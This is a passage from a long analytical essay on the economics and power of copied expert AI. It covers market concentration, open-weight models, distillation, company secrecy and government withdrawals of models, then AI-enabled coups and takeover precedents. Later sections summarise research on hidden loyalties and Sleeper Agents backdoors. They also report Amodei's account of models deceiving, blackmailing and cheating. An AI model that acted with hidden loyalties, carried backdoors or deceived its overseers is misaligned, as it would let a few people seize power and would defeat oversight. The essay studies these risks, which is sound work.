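In the Finnish study by Aghion and colleagues, inventors received 8 percent of the gains at a typical innovating company and entrepreneurs 45 percent. An AI inventor draws no wage, so the model's owner and the company renting the model would divide its 8 percent. Their shares would depend largely on how many good models the company can choose from.

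### Why the gains might stay with a few owners

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) examines whether a few companies will end up controlling the market for AI models. Much of its argument rests on costs. Training a leading model is very expensive, but each answer costs little, and the same model can check computer code, plan a holiday and give health advice. A company with many customers can therefore spread the cost of training more thinly than a small rival can.

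Training costs have also risen fast. Korinek and Vipra cite estimates that the computing for Google's Gemini Ultra cost $130 million in 2023 and that spending on frontier models had been growing about 3.1-fold a year. If that growth continued, a comparable flagship model would cost nearly $4 billion in 2026. As entry becomes more expensive, a market of a given size can support fewer companies. The market is growing too, and Korinek and Vipra didn't know whether it would grow faster than training costs.

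They also see a risk that the AI market will tip, as many digital platform markets did. Dozens of companies enter and lose money for years, most give up, and the survivors raise prices. AI companies resemble the platforms in their high fixed costs and their users' reluctance to switch. One important difference is that a person who uses ChatGPT gains almost nothing when a friend joins, whereas a social network is useless without friends.

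AI companies can use their product to build its successor, which is another advantage that platforms lacked. A company with better internal models can do AI research faster, so its lead may grow. If a company starts six months ahead of an otherwise equally fast rival, and its better models make its research 20 percent faster, its lead will be nearly eleven months after two years. In late 2026 the leading companies have stronger models than the ones they sell, so a rival that catches up with the best public model may still be behind.

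So far, leads have tended to shrink. When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 AI developers had models that outscored the original GPT-4 on a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. But AI did much less of the research then. Korinek and Vipra's evidence for the feedback loop was that AI produced more than a quarter of Google's new code. AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies, so the loop should be stronger, although a company's closest rivals also benefit from it.

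### How the gains get out

The owner of an expert AI model can keep only a small part of the value it creates if a rival's model is nearly as good. Suppose the best model's work on some task is worth $100 to a customer, a rival's work is worth $90, and either costs $5 to provide. If competition pushes the rival's price down to $5, a customer who buys from the rival comes out $85 ahead, so the leader can charge at most $15 and keep $10 of the $95 total gain. If the rival's work were worth only $40, the leader could charge $65 and keep $60. If the rival couldn't do the task at all, the leader could charge almost $100. In this example, the owner's profit depends on its lead over the next-best model.

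Anthropic's accounts provide some evidence of this. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced the company's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, or about 5 percent of second-quarter revenue. According to Korinek and Vipra, OpenAI had already cut the price of a given amount of GPT-4 output by 92 percent in less than 20 months.

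Open-weight models limit how much any owner can charge, because anybody with enough chips can run one without paying its developer. In late 2026 the best of them are Chinese and some months behind the best closed models. That lag hardly matters to many customers. Christian Catalini, a research scientist at MIT, argues that once a model is good enough for a job, most companies care more about cost, control and how well it fits their work.

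A lead of a few months can be worth far more in other fields. Catalini's examples are cybersecurity, where small advantages greatly affect what customers will pay, and medicine, where an owner can patent discoveries. If a company's instances discover a drug six months before an open-weight model would have, the company can keep others from selling that drug for most of the next 20 years, even though models with the same ability spread quickly.

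The supply of open-weight models depends on companies that have a reason to give them away. Korinek and Vipra explain that Meta, which earns its money from advertising, released its early Llama models when it was too far behind to sell them. A company that far behind loses little by publishing its models and may gain a following. It would lose much more if it were ahead, so we can't assume that open-weight developers will keep publishing if they catch up.

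Another route is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. This takes a large number of questions and answers but no stolen files. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). Reuters (2026), in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*, quotes one US official who considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people who know the Chinese companies call it one factor among several. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict distillation in their terms of use, but an owner that sells answers can't easily tell an ordinary customer from one collecting answers to train a model.

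Distillation requires access to a model's answers. An owner can prevent it by keeping the model for internal use, but then has to make money from what the model discovers or builds.

Employees still leave, as they left Shockley. Korinek and Vipra note that new AI companies often have to hire from the market leaders and pay extra to do so. Frey (2025) warns in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* that contracts forbidding staff to join a competitor slow this hiring in the United States. Even without such contracts, an engineer who leaves OpenAI takes less with her than Shockley's engineers did. She knows how her colleagues trained the model, but she can't legally take the model file and won't have the chips to run a million copies of it. As AI does more of the research, she may also know less about how the next model works.

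Chatterji and colleagues suggest that if AI becomes very good at working out how a competitor's product or process works, companies may not be able to keep their methods secret for long, which would help everyone who is behind. The researchers see earning any profit from ideas as a core challenge once genius is a commodity. This is speculative, but it fits the example above, in which customers keep most of the value because two models are nearly equal.

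### Who has gained so far

Most of the measured benefit of AI chatbots has gone to their users. The economist Avinash Collis estimated that Americans gained $97 billion from generative AI in 2024, beyond what they paid for it, while the companies providing it had about $7 billion in US revenue. On those figures, consumers received about 93 percent of the gains.

The estimates come from asking people how much money they would want in return for giving up AI. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked roughly 1,900 American users in March 2026 whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. From the share who said yes at each price, they calculated that the average user would want $124.50. Multiplied by 115 million users and 12 months, that comes to $172 billion a year. The newest figure,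 from Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?*, is $183 billion for July 2026, up 58 percent in a year. The increase since March came from new users, while the average value per user fell slightly.

Users varied widely around that average. Half said they would give up AI for a month for about $11, while 12 percent turned down $500. If everyone valued AI as the median user does, the March total would be $16 billion instead of $172 billion. Nobody actually had to give up AI, so the answers may also be unreliable, although the people who refused $500 could make the true average higher.

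The question was about losing every AI tool at once. A person who lost only ChatGPT could switch to Claude or Gemini, so no single company can charge close to $124.50 a month. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in value between users of different tools, which is consistent with the tools being close substitutes.

It is tempting to set these figures beside the historical ones:

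| Case | Innovators' share of the benefit | What counts as their share |
|---|---|---|
| American business, 1948–2001 (Nordhaus) | 2.2% | Profit above a normal return |
| American research, if its funders only broke even (from Jones and Summers) | 7.5% to 25% | Enough to repay the spending |
| Generative AI in 2024 (Collis) | About 7% | All US revenue |
| Generative AI in 2025–26 (from Brynjolfsson and colleagues) | About 8% | A forecast of consumer revenue worldwide |

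The AI figures are similar to the older ones, but they use revenue where Nordhaus used profit. Revenue is far larger than profit, so the AI companies' share would be smaller than 7 or 8 percent on his definition. However, both AI estimates compare revenue only with what users gain directly, and the last one leaves out sales to businesses. Its revenue figure is $14.2 billion for four large companies in all of 2025, whereas Anthropic alone took in $17 billion from all its customers worldwide in the third quarter of 2026. No one has yet measured what the business customers gained.

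By Nordhaus's definition, Anthropic captured nothing that quarter. Nolan reports an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. The company blamed the loss mainly on computing power it had rented at short notice and high prices. It also booked $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations. Without those charges and stock-based pay, its operating profit would have been 15 percent of revenue.

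The headline losses are much bigger but much less informative. According to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026), Anthropic lost $104 billion in the first nine months of the year on revenue of $33.2 billion, but $94 billion of that loss was an accounting adjustment for its financing agreements. Nolan explains that most of the third quarter's loss came from the rising value of convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. These notes usually gain value when investors think the company is worth more, so a large part of the loss reflects optimism about Anthropic's future profits.

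### Why these figures say little about the long run

Investors are paying for profits they expect later. Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, though the Associated Press reports that only $70 billion is due in the next 12 months. Those commitments make sense only if the company expects to earn far more than it does now. It might do so by serving many more customers at thin margins, which would leave most of the benefit with the public. It might instead outlast its rivals and raise prices.

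People often compare AI to the railroads, but they draw opposite lessons. Catalini cites estimates that American railroads earned their investors 3.5 percent a year in 1890, while the return to society was 48 percent. More than 100 railroad companies went into receivership after the Panic of 1893, but their tracks remained for everyone to use. He expects AI companies to have similar trouble keeping the value they create. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a railroad-style bust could let the dominant AI companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. Both could be right, since a bust that makes computing cheap for everyone may also leave fewer companies selling it.

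Catalini's own historical example complicates premise 3. Much of the railroads' value went to farmers and shoppers, but some went to Standard Oil, which shipped so much oil that it could make the railroads pay it rebates. In his view, value goes to whoever owns the scarce things a new technology needs. For AI, those could be chips, private data or a large customer base. So even if AI developers keep little of the value, it might go to a few other companies.

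A more basic problem with using chatbot surveys to test premise 3 is that the premise is about the value of discoveries, while the surveys measure what people gain from asking questions, drafting letters and getting help with code. If an AI company used its instances to find a drug, patented it and sold it at a high price, people's answers about giving up ChatGPT for a month would not reflect any of this.

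Premise 5 therefore holds only in part for the sharing of gains. Ideas are still nonrival and competitors can still imitate them, so competition can spread the benefits of copied expert AI as it has spread those of most inventions. But the experts' own wishes no longer help to spread them. People will share widely in the gains as long as several owners have models of similar quality, which could change if one company built much better models than the others.

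### What companies published and what they kept

Until ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, most AI companies shared their research on how to build models quite freely. Korinek and Vipra say fierce competition ended this openness, making it harder for newcomers to catch up. In 2026 the same companies publish many of their models' discoveries but keep the models and the methods for building them.

*Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) describes a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. An OpenAI model found the proof on October 18, the company had a computer-checked version the next day, and it published both for free on October 26. Merton's explanation of why scientists publish seems to apply to companies too, because a theorem is hard to charge for but a famous proof is excellent advertising for the model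 that found it.

That incentive is much weaker when a company can profit from a result by keeping it secret. A company whose instances found a better way to trade shares or make chips would have the same reasons to keep it secret as the Medallion fund. The public record includes the theorems that AI companies released in 2026 but not the discoveries they kept, so it probably makes them look more open than they are.

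Cryptography is a harder case, because a discovery can be dangerous as well as valuable. On November 30 Anthropic published four papers with results from an internal Claude model on lattice cryptography, a type of encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Three of the papers support the security of certain lattice systems, and the other describes a new attack, according to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026). A quantum computer could use the attack on certain lattice problems, and the time needed grows far more slowly than exponentially with the size of the problem.

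In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group found that the attack doesn't break the two main US standards based on lattices. The panel expects the attack to improve and advises everyone to continue moving to the new standards. Publishing the attack helped here, because outside experts could check the result and engineers can allow for it. If the attack had broken a standard that banks already relied on, publishing it immediately would have helped thieves as well.

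Other findings that week, about cryptography now in use, were kept secret instead. US officials urged a faster move to new encryption because of them, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The Record (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...*, reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency described these discoveries as separate from Anthropic's. They may have nothing to do with AI. Still, they show that secrecy can serve the public for a while by giving people time to replace a weak system before criminals learn how to break it. But the few people who know the weakness could use it, and everybody else has to trust them not to.

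Such secrets may not last as long as GCHQ's did. GCHQ's researchers were about six years ahead of Diffie and Hellman, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic released proofs of Valiant's conjecture on the same day. If several companies run similar models on the same problems, a company that hides a discovery can expect a rival to find it soon. Rediscovery is less likely for problems that only one company thinks to study, and the public still learns nothing if every discoverer stays silent.

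Companies also decide when to release models. In September, OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). One company made that decision for every copy at once, even if most people would want a company to hold back an unsafe model.

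### When a government decides

Governments can overrule the owner. In June 2026, the White House issued an executive order calling for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to the best models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on July 1. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

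The Commerce Department needed to deal with only one company to take two kinds of AI expert away from all their users for 19 days. No government could do this to human experts. The Nazi government removed the physicist Max Born and hundreds of other scientists from their posts, but Born continued his career in Britain, and many of the others also took their skills abroad. The Commerce Department couldn't have withdrawn an open-weight model either, because people around the world would already have had the file.

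Catalini thinks governments limit the power of AI companies. If a model becomes important enough, a state can buy up its running time, demand access or nationalize the company, so he thinks AI companies will have to be "successful, but not too successful" to stay free of state control. This may limit what the owners keep, but the public wouldn't necessarily get the rest, because a government that takes control of a model can restrict it as easily as share it. The Information (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that outsiders couldn't find out how the June arrangements worked.

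### The Bell Labs decree

In 1949 the US government sued the Bell System for monopolizing telephone equipment. Bell ran most of the country's telephones, and its research arm, Bell Labs, had invented the transistor. To settle the case in 1956, Bell agreed to license all its existing patents for free and to stay out of every other industry.

In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) measured the decree's effect by comparing Bell's patents with similar patents owned by other companies. They counted how often later American patents cited each one, as a sign that somebody had built on it. In a 2017 summary of the work, Watzinger and colleagues report that the decree freed 7,820 patents, or 1.3 percent of those in force in the United States. Over the next five years, other companies built on them 17 percent more than they otherwise would have.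 Young companies, small companies and individual inventors accounted for more than two-thirds of the increase.

Almost none of the increase was in telecommunications, the industry the government had been trying to open to competition. Anybody could now use Bell's telephone patents, but Bell still owned the local telephone companies, which bought their equipment from Bell's factories and refused to connect telephones that anyone else had made. A rival could build a better telephone and have nobody to sell it to. The free licenses worked in other industries, where Bell owned patents but didn't control the customers.

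The law can force an owner to share its ideas, and innovation can benefit long afterward. Frey makes a broader case for this kind of policy. He credits American antitrust cases against IBM and AT&T with opening the computer industry to newcomers, and thinks major advances come from many people trying different things.

A Bell decree for AI would be harder to write. Bell's patents were public documents, so other companies needed only permission to use what they could already read. To share a closed model, its owner would have to hand over a secret file, which nobody could take back if it proved dangerous. Korinek and Vipra suggest milder measures, such as making companies disclose research results, giving outsiders quick access to the best models, and banning unfair discrimination between customers, as the law does for electric utilities. They add that safety may limit how much companies should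 disclose.

The failure in telecommunications is a warning for all such plans. An AI company forced to license its model to everyone could still control the chips that run it or the office software through which most people use it. The Bell case also took seven years. At that pace, a government suit filed against OpenAI on the day ChatGPT appeared would end in late 2029.

### Walls or experiments

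In October 2026 the economists Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Gans argued on Twitter about who should control AI. Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate, had warned in February, on Me, Myself, and AI's *AI Is Not Improving Productivity* (2026), that current incentives push AI toward centralization. In the October exchange he asked whose objectives AI systems serve, since AI leaders have different interests from American workers and people in poor countries. He wrote that if AI is even half as important as its developers say, democratic institutions should decide its direction. He doesn't believe experts, or competition between companies and countries, can decide it for them.

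Gans agrees that a few people in AI companies are building their own preferences into systems that everyone uses, but he disagrees with Acemoglu about the remedy. By Gans's account, Acemoglu wants to confine AI to uses known to be safe, much as laboratories confine dangerous germs. Gans thinks this would slow discovery and leave experiments "in the hands of the few", and that most people would never have used AI if governments had taken this approach from the start. He would rather let people use AI widely and deal with problems as they appear, because society has long managed to live with flawed human beings.

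Restricting access to the best models could make concentration worse, because the companies and agencies with access would go on using them while everyone else waited. Korinek and Vipra's feedback loop would then help those insiders pull further ahead. But wide access wouldn't fix what Acemoglu is worried about. A small business that rents an AI model can experiment as much as it likes, but it has no say in what the owner trains the model to do, which discoveries the owner publishes or whether the model will be available next month.

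Their disagreement about risk depends on whether people can undo the damage. Gans's approach works well when an AI tool gives bad advice on a tax return, because someone can correct the mistake and the developer can improve the tool. It works badly for a method of breaking bank encryption, because by the time anyone sees the harm, the method may have spread to people who will never give it up.

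## Whether expertise turns into power

Acemoglu and Gans both worry that a few people will make decisions for everyone else. Premise 4 suggests that we needn't worry, because exceptional intellect has seldom brought power. In 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission took away the security clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs and had later argued against rushing to build a hydrogen bomb. He knew as much as before, but officials no longer had to listen to him. Von Neumann gained real power over nuclear policy when he joined the five-member commission a year later, but only because President Eisenhower had appointed him.

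### Intelligence, capability and power

Intelligence is the ability to learn, reason and solve unfamiliar problems. Capability is what a person or machine can do with the tools, knowledge and time available. Power is the ability to decide what happens even when other people object. A brilliant surgeon without an operating room has the intelligence to transplant a heart but not the capability. With an operating room she has both, but the hospital's director still has the power to close her department.

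One can easily define intelligence in a way that makes premise 4 false. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) recalls defining it as the ability to achieve one's goals across many areas. Someone pointed out that by this definition the most intelligent people alive would be Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Stalin would have ranked above all three. Patel concluded that power depends mostly on having the authority and trust to get large numbers of people to work together.

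Narayanan and Kapoor define power more broadly, as the ability to modify one's environment. That definition is useful for asking how technology has changed human life, since a bulldozer adds to its driver's power in that sense. But people who worry about concentrated power are worried about power over other people, so the narrower definition suits that question better.

### Why clever people rarely rule

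Grace argues that people are powerful mainly because they share what they learn. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice might spend all day getting a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob relies on other people's discoveries and on banks, messaging and other systems that help millions of strangers cooperate. Someone twice as clever as Bob would have a larger share of the same technology, not technology twice as good. That advantage seems modest, because people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, according to estimates Grace cites.

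Patel makes a similar point about Richard Trevithick, who developed the high-pressure steam engine and died poor. Trevithick gained little from his talent, but Britain had many people like him, and together they helped it build an empire.

These arguments are strong for individuals but much weaker for copied expert AI. Grace herself says that greater intelligence won't bring society-level achievements unless the intelligent entity is as large as a society. A million instances that share notes and divide up work are closer to a society than to Alice. Patel expects automated companies to outcompete everyone else by ordinary commercial means, and thinks this is more likely than one AI outwitting the world.

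Barak and Edelman explain the record differently in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. They think extra intelligence helps less as plans get longer, because companies and countries, like the weather, are too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead. As evidence, they use Swedish men's military service test scores from a study by Dal Bó and colleagues.

| Occupation | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean | Share of men with lower scores, on a bell curve | Yearly earnings, thousand kronor |
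|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 | 88% | 640 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 84% | 530 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 80% | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 76% | 802 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 73% | 679 |

The average doctor scores higher on intelligence than the average head of a large company, but the company head earns three times as much. Barak and Edelman say that if raw intelligence were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 percent of scorers.

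But the same data include heads of smaller companies, and scores rise steadily with company size, from 0.4 standard deviations above the mean at companies with 10 to 24 employees to 0.85 at the largest. So intelligence seems to help somewhat. The scores also don't show why leaders aren't cleverer. Extra intelligence may be of little use to them, or voters and boards may care more about other qualities, such as charm and connections, which an AI's owner may already have.

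Barak and Edelman add that long plans are hard to learn by trial and error. If each step has a 1 percent chance of ruining the plan, a 100-step plan succeeds 37 percent of the time, but a 1,000-step plan succeeds about once in 23,000 tries. A system in training would almost never have a success to learn from. They wrote this when GPT-3 was a leading model. The length of the software tasks that AI can complete has since doubled every few months, though running a country for a decade is a very different task.

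Barak and Edelman conclude that the relevant contest is between AI systems with long-term plans of their own and humans who have AI engineers and advisers. In their example, a company with a human chief executive and an AI staff could compete with a company run entirely by AI. This may well be right, but it offers little reassurance to a third company with no AI staff. They deliberately leave aside what people might do to each other with AI.

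### Limits outside the machine

Narayanan and Kapoor make the most developed argument. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) describes AI as a tool, comparable to electricity or the internet, that people can and should keep under control. They expect people and organizations to stay in charge even when AI is far more advanced, and a growing share of human work to consist of controlling it.

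They restated the idea in September 2025 in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. An AI system does no good or harm until somebody puts it to use, so companies, lawmakers and users have many chances to intervene. Many of the limits on its power lie outside the system, so it can't overcome them by improving its own design. For example, a model that becomes twice as skilled at finance still needs somebody to open a bank account for it.

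They also made two testable predictions, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The first now looks doubtful. In a comparison by the forecasting site Metaculus for the summer of 2026, the best bots only matched a team of professional forecasters, but the professionals had been far ahead in the spring of 2025.

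In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. In a separate note, he writes that people don't need to check every task but must stay involved at enough points to understand and direct the whole process. This involvement slows the work down, but he considers it essential for staying in control. A fully closed loop of self-improvement could remove that involvement, so he would rather regulate the loop than the size of models.

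Narayanan and Kapoor say the limits on AI "are (and should be)" external, and they call their view as much a prescription as a prediction. The prescription is reasonable advice for a democracy, but it doesn't help forecast what a ruler would do if he wanted to remove the human checks.

### Adding the conquerors

Most famous geniuses, such as Kurt Gödel, never tried to rule anybody, so their lack of power doesn't show whether exceptional ability can bring it. To find out, we should also look at people who wanted power and had a talent for getting it, such as Augustus, Napoleon and Bismarck. Premise 4 looks much weaker when they are included. It isn't refuted, because far more people with similar ambitions failed, and most of them left few records.

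Daniel Kokotajlo, later a coauthor of the scenario *AI 2027*, picked three especially dramatic cases of conquest in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020). Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell in 1521. Francisco Pizarro had 168 men when he captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532. Afonso de Albuquerque, with a small fleet and rarely more than about 2,000 men, took the ports of Goa, Malacca and Hormuz between 1510 and 1515, which gave Portugal a hold on the trade of the Indian Ocean. Kokotajlo argued that a small group doesn't need an overwhelming advantage to take over a much larger society, because experience, diplomatic cunning and somewhat better technology had been enough in these cases.

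Historians object that this leaves out most of the people who did the fighting. Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) stresses that the Spaniards' local allies vastly outnumbered them. At the siege of the Aztec capital, fewer than a thousand Spaniards fought beside tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and others who had their own reasons to hate the Aztecs. Smallpox had reached the city the year before and killed the emperor Cuitláhuac. Atahualpa had just won a civil war against his half-brother, and many of the Inca empire's subjects soon sided with the Spaniards.

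Disease can't explain Albuquerque's success, since people around the Indian Ocean already had the same diseases as the Portuguese. But he too had local help, including from Timoji, a privateer who urged him to attack Goa. He held ports rather than the lands behind them, and he failed to take Aden in 1513.

All three of Kokotajlo's examples succeeded. Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men and similar advantages, and only four of them reached Mexico. So the conquistadors show that a small group can sometimes seize a great deal of power, but not how often. Cortés would probably have died in Mexico without the Tlaxcalans, who could have refused to help him. This matters for AI because an attacker with enough AI labor might need fewer allies.

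Once somebody has power, their personal qualities can affect millions of people. Benjamin Jones, who built the model of research tasks, and Benjamin Olken tested this in *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005). They used the same method as the studies of dead scientists, looking at 57 national leaders since the Second World War who died in office of natural causes or in accidents. Economic growth often changed noticeably after the death. They estimated that a leader who is one standard deviation better raises growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year. The effect was strongest under autocrats and weak where legislatures and parties constrained the leader.

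Jones and Olken measured leaders' quality by results, so we can't tell from their study whether clever leaders do better. But it shows that how much one person matters depends heavily on what other people can stop them from doing.

### People who could refuse

Even an autocrat needs soldiers, tax collectors, engineers and clerks. In March 1920, right-wing troops seized Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor of Germany. Civil servants ignored his orders, the central bank wouldn't give him money, and workers called a general strike that stopped trains and cut off electricity. Kapp gave up after four days. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners ordered an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament building. The unit's officers refused, and the coup collapsed.

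The Nobel laureate economist Roger Myerson modeled the leader's side of this in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (2008). A leader who wants power has to promise rewards to his supporters, but once he wins he is tempted to break his promises. Supporters foresee this and won't help him. He can recruit more of them by letting them meet as a court, where they could jointly depose him, because this makes his promises believable. In this model, leaders accept limits on their power because they need help to get it.

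Refusal is an unreliable check on power. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the demonstrators in Beijing. The army replaced and imprisoned him, and other commanders obeyed. Objectors rarely stop anything unless many people object at once or the objectors are very hard to replace.

Exceptional scientists have faced an extreme form of this check, since they usually had a few assistants and no soldiers. But most of them also wanted to do science, which is a second explanation for premise 4. An AI's owner may not share that preference, and the AI would do whatever job the owner gave it.

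### Labor that does what it is told

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove the need for human cooperation. They describe three dangers. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems openly loyal to him. A developer could give its models a hidden loyalty that remains when other institutions adopt them. Or a few people could have sole access to the best AI for planning, hacking and designing weapons. Any of these would end in a seizure of power only if several things went right for the plotters.

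First, AI has to do work that the plotters would otherwise need people for. It can already do much of the computer work, such as writing software, sorting intelligence and drafting orders. It can't yet replace an infantry battalion, since there aren't enough capable robots. Amodei considers AI's lack of a body the best objection to the idea that it could take over, but answers that it could control existing machines, such as self-driving cars, or speed up the building of new ones. He also points out that people often act for someone they have never met. AI doesn't have to do every job, though. If a coup that once needed 10,000 willing people needs only 500, the plotters have far fewer people to persuade and fewer who might reveal the plot.

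Next, the AI has to obey the plotter. Amodei says developers have seen models deceive, blackmail and cheat, and describes training as more like growing something than building it. A plotter couldn't rely on such a model any more than the public could. However, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere showed in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that hidden behavior can survive standard safety training. They had trained models to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. A model that could secretly help one person take over a country would need to be much more sophisticated, and nobody has publicly shown one.

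The plotters also need an advantage over everybody else's AI. If research effort by AI grows fivefold each year, as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, a rival six months behind has a bit less than half of the leader's effort. With 25-fold growth, the rival has a fifth. So a lead of a few months, which is about what the best companies have over the open-weight developers, could become much more dangerous if progress sped up.

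Finally, they must succeed before anyone stops them. This would be hard for an AI company, which depends on its staff and power supply and is subject to a government that can intervene. In June 2026, an order from the Commerce Department was enough to make Anthropic withdraw two models. A head of state would find it much easier, because he already commands the army and the police and could replace reluctant people one office at a time while calling it modernization. Of the three dangers, a head of state seizing power seems the most plausible, because it requires the least secrecy and the smallest technical lead.

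Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that developers train models to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders inspect them for hidden loyalties, and share the strongest capabilities among several institutions. Training models to refuse would give AI labor some of the ability to resist orders that soldiers and clerks have always had. It would protect the public only if the people in charge couldn't secretly remove the refusal by retraining the models.

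### A country, a company or a tool

Amodei illustrates the danger with a "country of geniuses." He asks readers to imagine being the national security adviser who has to respond when its 50 million people appear. They can take ten mental actions for each one of ours, which amounts to the thinking of 500 million people, more than the population of the United States.

He thinks such a country would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to, because it could work on weapons, hacking, diplomacy and manufacturing at the same time. But he rejects the view that AI systems will inevitably seek power. In his experience, models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from their training text, and don't pursue one narrow goal. He is more worried that some of those motives will be strange or destructive in ways nobody predicted.

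Comparing the instances to a country gives a good sense of how much work they could do, but it overstates their independence. A country has land, food and an army, and its people usually share some loyalty to each other. Copied expert AI runs in buildings in somebody else's country, on electricity that others supply. A government could cut the power, at least until so many hospitals, banks and armies depended on the AI that doing so would be a disaster.

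Grace prefers to compare AI to corporations. She argues that if an AI is dangerous because it pursues goals that differ from ours with more ability than any individual, then so is a corporation, and corporations haven't destroyed us. She notes the possible reply that corporations are made of people, who can rein them in.

The East India Company shows how much that reply matters. It started in 1600 as a group of London merchants, and by the early nineteenth century it ruled much of India with a private army of around 260,000 men, roughly twice the size of Britain's. A corporation can hold a great deal of power over people who never agreed to it. But the Company's power depended on its employees, and most of its soldiers were Indian. In 1857 a large part of them mutinied, and the next year the British government took over the Company's territories. A company whose workforce consisted of AI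 instances would face a mutiny only if the models themselves rebelled.

Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison of AI to a tool is the best description of who gives the orders today, but it is reassuring only about the AI itself. It still matters who owns the tool, just as it matters who has the rifles even though a rifle has no ambitions. The worst case for most people may be a tool that can do as much work as a whole country and has a single owner.

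A power grab by AI systems and one by their owners need separate responses, because measures against one can make the other worse.

| | AI systems gain power for themselves | Owners gain power through AI |
|---|---|---|
| What it requires | Systems with aims of their own that people fail to notice or stop | Systems that obey, and an owner who wants control |
| If the income from AI work goes to its owners | The systems have less to build on | The owners have more to build on |
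| If developers make AI reliably obedient | The danger shrinks | The danger may grow |
| If people keep checking the AI's work | Helps | Helps only if the checkers can refuse the owner |

Much of the evidence for premise 4, including Grace's point about who gets the income, is reassuring only about the middle column.

### Hayek and the person on the spot

Lee offers a reason why the owners might not get very strong either. In Understanding AI, he draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument against central planning. Hayek said that the knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among millions of people. A shipping agent, for example, knows which truck is about to leave half empty. No planner could collect all of this knowledge in time, so decisions should be left to the people who have it. Lee argues that, similarly, rocket companies will have the best AI for designing rockets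 because they know the most about them, chip companies will have the best AI for chips, and armies won't share what they know with a rogue AI.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens Hayek's case in two ways. It can turn knowledge that used to be in people's heads into data that a headquarters can own, and it can process far more of that data than any human manager.

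Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, say of two cafés. Each manager decides how much effort to put into learning what her neighborhood likes. Two numbers matter most:

- λ (lambda, unrelated to the λ for duplicated research) is how many times more valuable her extra effort becomes when headquarters runs both cafés together.
- α (alpha) is the share of her effort's value that she could still get without headquarters, if she owned her café.

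The people in the model divide the profit according to what each adds, averaged over every order in which they could have joined the business. Leaving out a part that is the same either way, a manager's reward for extra effort is proportional to

headquarters owns the cafés: λ/6

managers own the cafés: 1/6 + α/2

Headquarters always has at least as much reason to invest when it owns everything. Central ownership is therefore sure to be better if λ/6 is larger than 1/6 + α/2, which means

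λ > 1 + 3α

If a manager could get a fifth of the value alone, coordination has to make her effort at least 1.6 times as valuable.

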